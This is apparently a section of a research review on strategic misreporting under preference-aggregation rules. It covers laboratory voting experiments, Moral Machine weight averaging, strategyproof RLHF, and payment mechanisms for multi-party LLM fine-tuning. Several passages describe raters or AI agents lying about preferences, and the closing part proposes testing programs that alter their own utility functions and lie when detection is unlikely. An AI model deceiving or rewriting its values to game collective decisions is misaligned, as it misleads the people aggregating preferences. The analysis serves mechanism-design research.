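Under MaxParC, a member can still gain by hardening its position. If member 2 will support D but not C, member 1 does better to support D too, which gives it 0.7 rather than the 0.5 it expects without a compromise. But member 2 cannot push member 1's expected utility below 0.5, whereas under Nash's bargaining rule a threat to destroy one dollar was enough to win the whole of another. This guarantee under MaxParC depends on each voter having only one vote. If member 2 could make two copies of itself, member 1's guaranteed share would fall from a half to a quarter.

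## Experiments with averaging rules

Theory predicts that people will exaggerate when a group averages their reports and tell the truth when it takes the median. In laboratory experiments, people exaggerate under averages as predicted, but they are often dishonest under medians too. Work on AI systems has relied more on proofs and simulations, which show how far a lie could shift the result but usually assume that participants will lie whenever lying benefits them.

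### Dividing a budget in the laboratory

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had groups vote on how much of a public good to provide and used the mean vote as the result. The experimenters assigned each participant's preferences, so they could tell which votes were honest. Earlier theories had disagreed about how much people would distort their votes. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found that many people exaggerate when they can easily see which exaggeration would help, and they describe the 2011 findings as consistent with this.

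Puppe and Rollmann's 120 participants, mainly students in Karlsruhe, worked in fixed groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. The experimenters assigned each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's division came to it. An exact match paid €2 for the round, but a division with 10 units in the wrong project paid 42 cents.

Half of the groups used the mean. The others took the median report for each project and scaled the three medians to add up to 100. Each group played 24 rounds. Participants knew only their own ideals in 15 rounds and knew everyone's in the other nine.

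In one set of ideals, the predicted equilibrium under the mean has everyone demand the whole budget for their favourite project:

| Participant | Ideal division | Predicted report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20, 60 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 2 | 10, 65, 25 | 0, 100, 0 |
| 3 | 10, 8, 82 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 4 | 70, 10, 20 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 85 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Mean | 23, 22.6, 54.4 | 20, 20, 60 |

If everyone in the same group reported honestly, the medians would be 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The scaling lets participant 1 gain by lying. If participant 1 asks for 35 units for each of the first two projects and only 30 for the third, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. These double to 20, 20 and 60, exactly the division this participant wants. Nobody in this position found this lie, or a similar one available with another set of ideals.

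| | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 6% | 19% |
| Reports that matched the predicted equilibrium | 36% | 17% |
| Group results that matched it | 3% | 14% |
| Pareto optimal results when everyone's ideals were known | 65% | 89% |
| Average payment per round | 33 cents | 39 cents |

With practice, participants almost stopped reporting their ideals honestly under the mean. When they knew only their own ideals, 21% of reports were honest in the first round with a new set of ideals and 2% in the fifth. The equilibrium matched 36% of reports, and another 13% came close. Group results rarely matched the equilibrium, because one person's departure from it is enough to move the mean.

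People did worse when the best exaggeration was less obvious. In another set of ideals, two participants each wanted 55 units for the third project, but the other three would already be demanding everything for it, so those two had to demand everything for a project they cared less about. Only 11% of reports in that set matched the equilibrium, though 28% were the best reply to the others' reports in the previous round.

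The low rate of honesty under the median is more surprising, because an honest report was part of the predicted equilibrium for 18 of the 20 positions a participant could be in. But many of these participants had nothing to lose by lying. If the median thermostat setting is 7, a member whose ideal is 9 can report 10 without changing the median. About 60% of the reports, many of them dishonest, were best replies to honest reports from everyone else. When participants knew everyone's ideals, those whose own report would set the median were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Some participants said they had lied to irritate the rest of the group.

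Even so, groups that used the median earned more. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideals so that both rules had the same predicted result, and the difference therefore came from how people behaved. The payment scheme may have favored the median, since it paid so much for matching a member's ideal exactly. The median's advantage was only just statistically significant when measured by total distance from the members' ideals.

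A group could also discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) finds, both in theory and in the laboratory, that people go on exaggerating unless the rule discards nearly all the reports. Suppose five members want thermostat settings of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Under the plain mean, two of them report 0 and three report 10, which gives 6. If the group drops one report from each end, the same reports give 6.67. This is nearer the median ideal of 7, but the members exaggerate as much as before. Exaggeration stops helping them only when the group drops two reports from each end, which leaves the median.

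### Averaging people's moral preferences

The Moral Machine project asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, for example whether it should sacrifice its young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the answers to estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature of an outcome, then averaging the weights across people. A car would choose the outcome that scored higher under the averaged weights.

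Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed this proposal mathematically in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). In their model, a majority and a minority each have a single unit vector of weights. The rule averages these vectors in proportion to the groups' sizes, and only the direction of the average matters. The rule is therefore close to the normalised sum in the three-project example, except that the groups differ in size.

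The minority gets less than its share even if everyone is honest. For a minority of 30%, the model gives these results:

| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Disputed choices that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

Adding the minority's vector to the average turns the average away from the majority's vector. The minority's share of the disputed choices equals the angle of this turn divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. This share shrinks as the groups disagree more. Once they disagree on more than half of all choices, part of the minority's vector cancels part of the majority's instead of turning the average.

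If the groups can lie, the majority can always find a report that makes the average point in the direction of its own true vector. Suppose the majority's true vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1). The majority can report (0.90, −0.43), pretending to dislike what the minority likes. With 70% of the weight, its −0.43 contributes −0.30 to the average, which cancels the minority's contribution of 0.30. The majority then wins every dispute, and the minority cannot do better by lying in response. Member 3 told the same kind of lie in the three-project coalition, but here the larger group can cancel the smaller one's preferences completely.

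Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where neither group randomises. When the groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things, no such equilibrium exists, so whatever the two groups report, at least one can do better by changing its report. For a minority of 45%, this happens once the groups disagree on about 70% of choices.

The model assumes that everyone in a group has identical preferences and can report a vector directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not have to coordinate their lies. They may be right about which lies would benefit each person, but in a poll of millions, one person's answers hardly move the average, so few people would have much reason to work out which false answers would help.

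If the coalition took the median weight for each feature, no one in this model would lose by being honest, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. A random dictatorship would give a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes on average. Feffer and colleagues note an objection to letting one person's preferences settle such a serious matter, and suggest that voting may need to be combined with discussion.

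### Raters who train a language model

Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), raters may act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their choices. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask how much damage this could do and what developers would have to give up to prevent it.

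In one of their examples, restated here in terms of accuracy and humour, one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on humour. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike humour as much as it likes accuracy, the two opinions about humour cancel, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The liar gets an answer worth 0.75 to it instead of 0.5. The lie would still work if the developer rescaled both raters' vectors to length 1. A similar lie works against a method that tries to maximise the worst-off rater's score.

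Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one lying rater can eliminate almost all of the value. Suppose ten raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If the eleventh claims to value B at slightly more than 10, B wins, and the total true value falls from 10 to 0.01. In the proof, the liar pretends to care strongly about a feature of B that matters to nobody.

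This result depends on letting one rater claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. If the developer scaled every rater's utility function to a range of 1, the eleventh rater could add only 1 to B's total, and A would still win by a wide margin. The example is a good reason to normalise, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a rater could do by lying after normalisation.

With k raters, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, so with ten raters the loss could reach 90%. If the raters mostly agreed, the loss could be close to zero, since following any one of them would satisfy nearly everybody. The proof uses Gibbard's theorems and a case like that of the 1,000 voters whose shared second choice could never win.

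Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

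This guarantee holds only if the model can vary each feature separately, for example by making an answer longer without making it less polite. In that case, with perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, so no rater can gain by exaggerating.

The loss in quality is harder to estimate. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a bound on this loss that shrinks to zero as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided that each rater makes enough comparisons. But their proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give length a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6, so longer answers have the higher total value, but the median is −1, so the method chooses shorter ones. Adding more raters with the same mix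 of opinions would not change this.

### Charging for influence over the model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments instead. In its setting, several groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, share the cost of one language model. Each group submits a reward model, a program that scores answers, and reports how many members it has. The provider then chooses the language model with the highest total score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

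The paper proves that without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying about its preferences. If it sees some value in every possible answer but prefers some to others, it can understate the value of its least favourite. This makes the final model less likely to give that answer, whatever the other groups report.

To test this, Sun and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and two groups of simulated members. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The members were split three and seven, five and five, or seven and three. To save computing time, they trained a separate model for each reward, blended these models in different proportions and chose the best blend.

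A group could lie by claiming to have more members or by subtracting some of the other group's reward from the reward it reported. Both lies got the group a model it liked better. The provider then charged the groups Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, like those that would have stopped the river foundation's lie, adjusted for the penalty on changing the original model. With these payments, honesty left the group best off in every case tested.

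The payments do not reduce the quality of the model, because the provider still chooses the one with the highest total score, but calculating them takes extra computing. To measure exactly how much a group affects the others, the provider has to train another model without that group, so a hundred groups would require a hundred extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires almost no extra computing but no longer guarantees that honesty is best. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the provider to pay some of the groups.

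Their experiment shows that the lies work on a real language model, but because the experimenters chose the lies, it doesn't show whether the people behind a reward model would think of them. The Karlsruhe results suggest that people would often find a simple exaggeration and miss a complicated one.

AI systems acting as members might behave differently again. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models as advisers who know a number and want a listener to act on a somewhat higher one. Without guidance, the models reported the number plus the amount by which they wanted to raise it, so a listener who knew that amount could subtract it. In theory, such an adviser should give only a vague range. When told how many ranges to use, the strongest reasoning model gave the correct ones in 84% to 99% of its messages, while models without extended reasoning never did. But being vague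 would not have helped the models in this test, so the results do not show what they would do if it did. The test also had no averaging rule.

### Testing a real change of values

None of these experiments lets an agent change its utility function before it joins a coalition. Puppe and Rollmann paid participants according to ideals they could not alter, and Sun and colleagues judged the results with reward models that stayed the same whatever the groups reported. Both experiments therefore test misreporting by participants with fixed values.

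Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human raters often make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. An odd answer may therefore be neither a lie nor a change of values, which would make strategic raters harder to detect.

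The experiments on lying still give some evidence about changing values. In the test with harmless and funny answers, if the group that wanted humour had really come to dislike harmlessness, it would have submitted the same reward model as it would have by lying, and got the same language model. The test leaves out the downside of acting on the new values elsewhere.

Researchers could include this drawback by letting a program choose its successor's utility function. The successor would use that function both in the coalition and in decisions it made alone, and the researchers would score all the results by the original function. They could also vary how often the coalition detected lies. If the theory is right, programs should lie when detection is unlikely and make small, real changes to their values when it is likely. A strategy-proof rule should remove the incentive to do either, as long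 as changing values affects only the rule's decisions.
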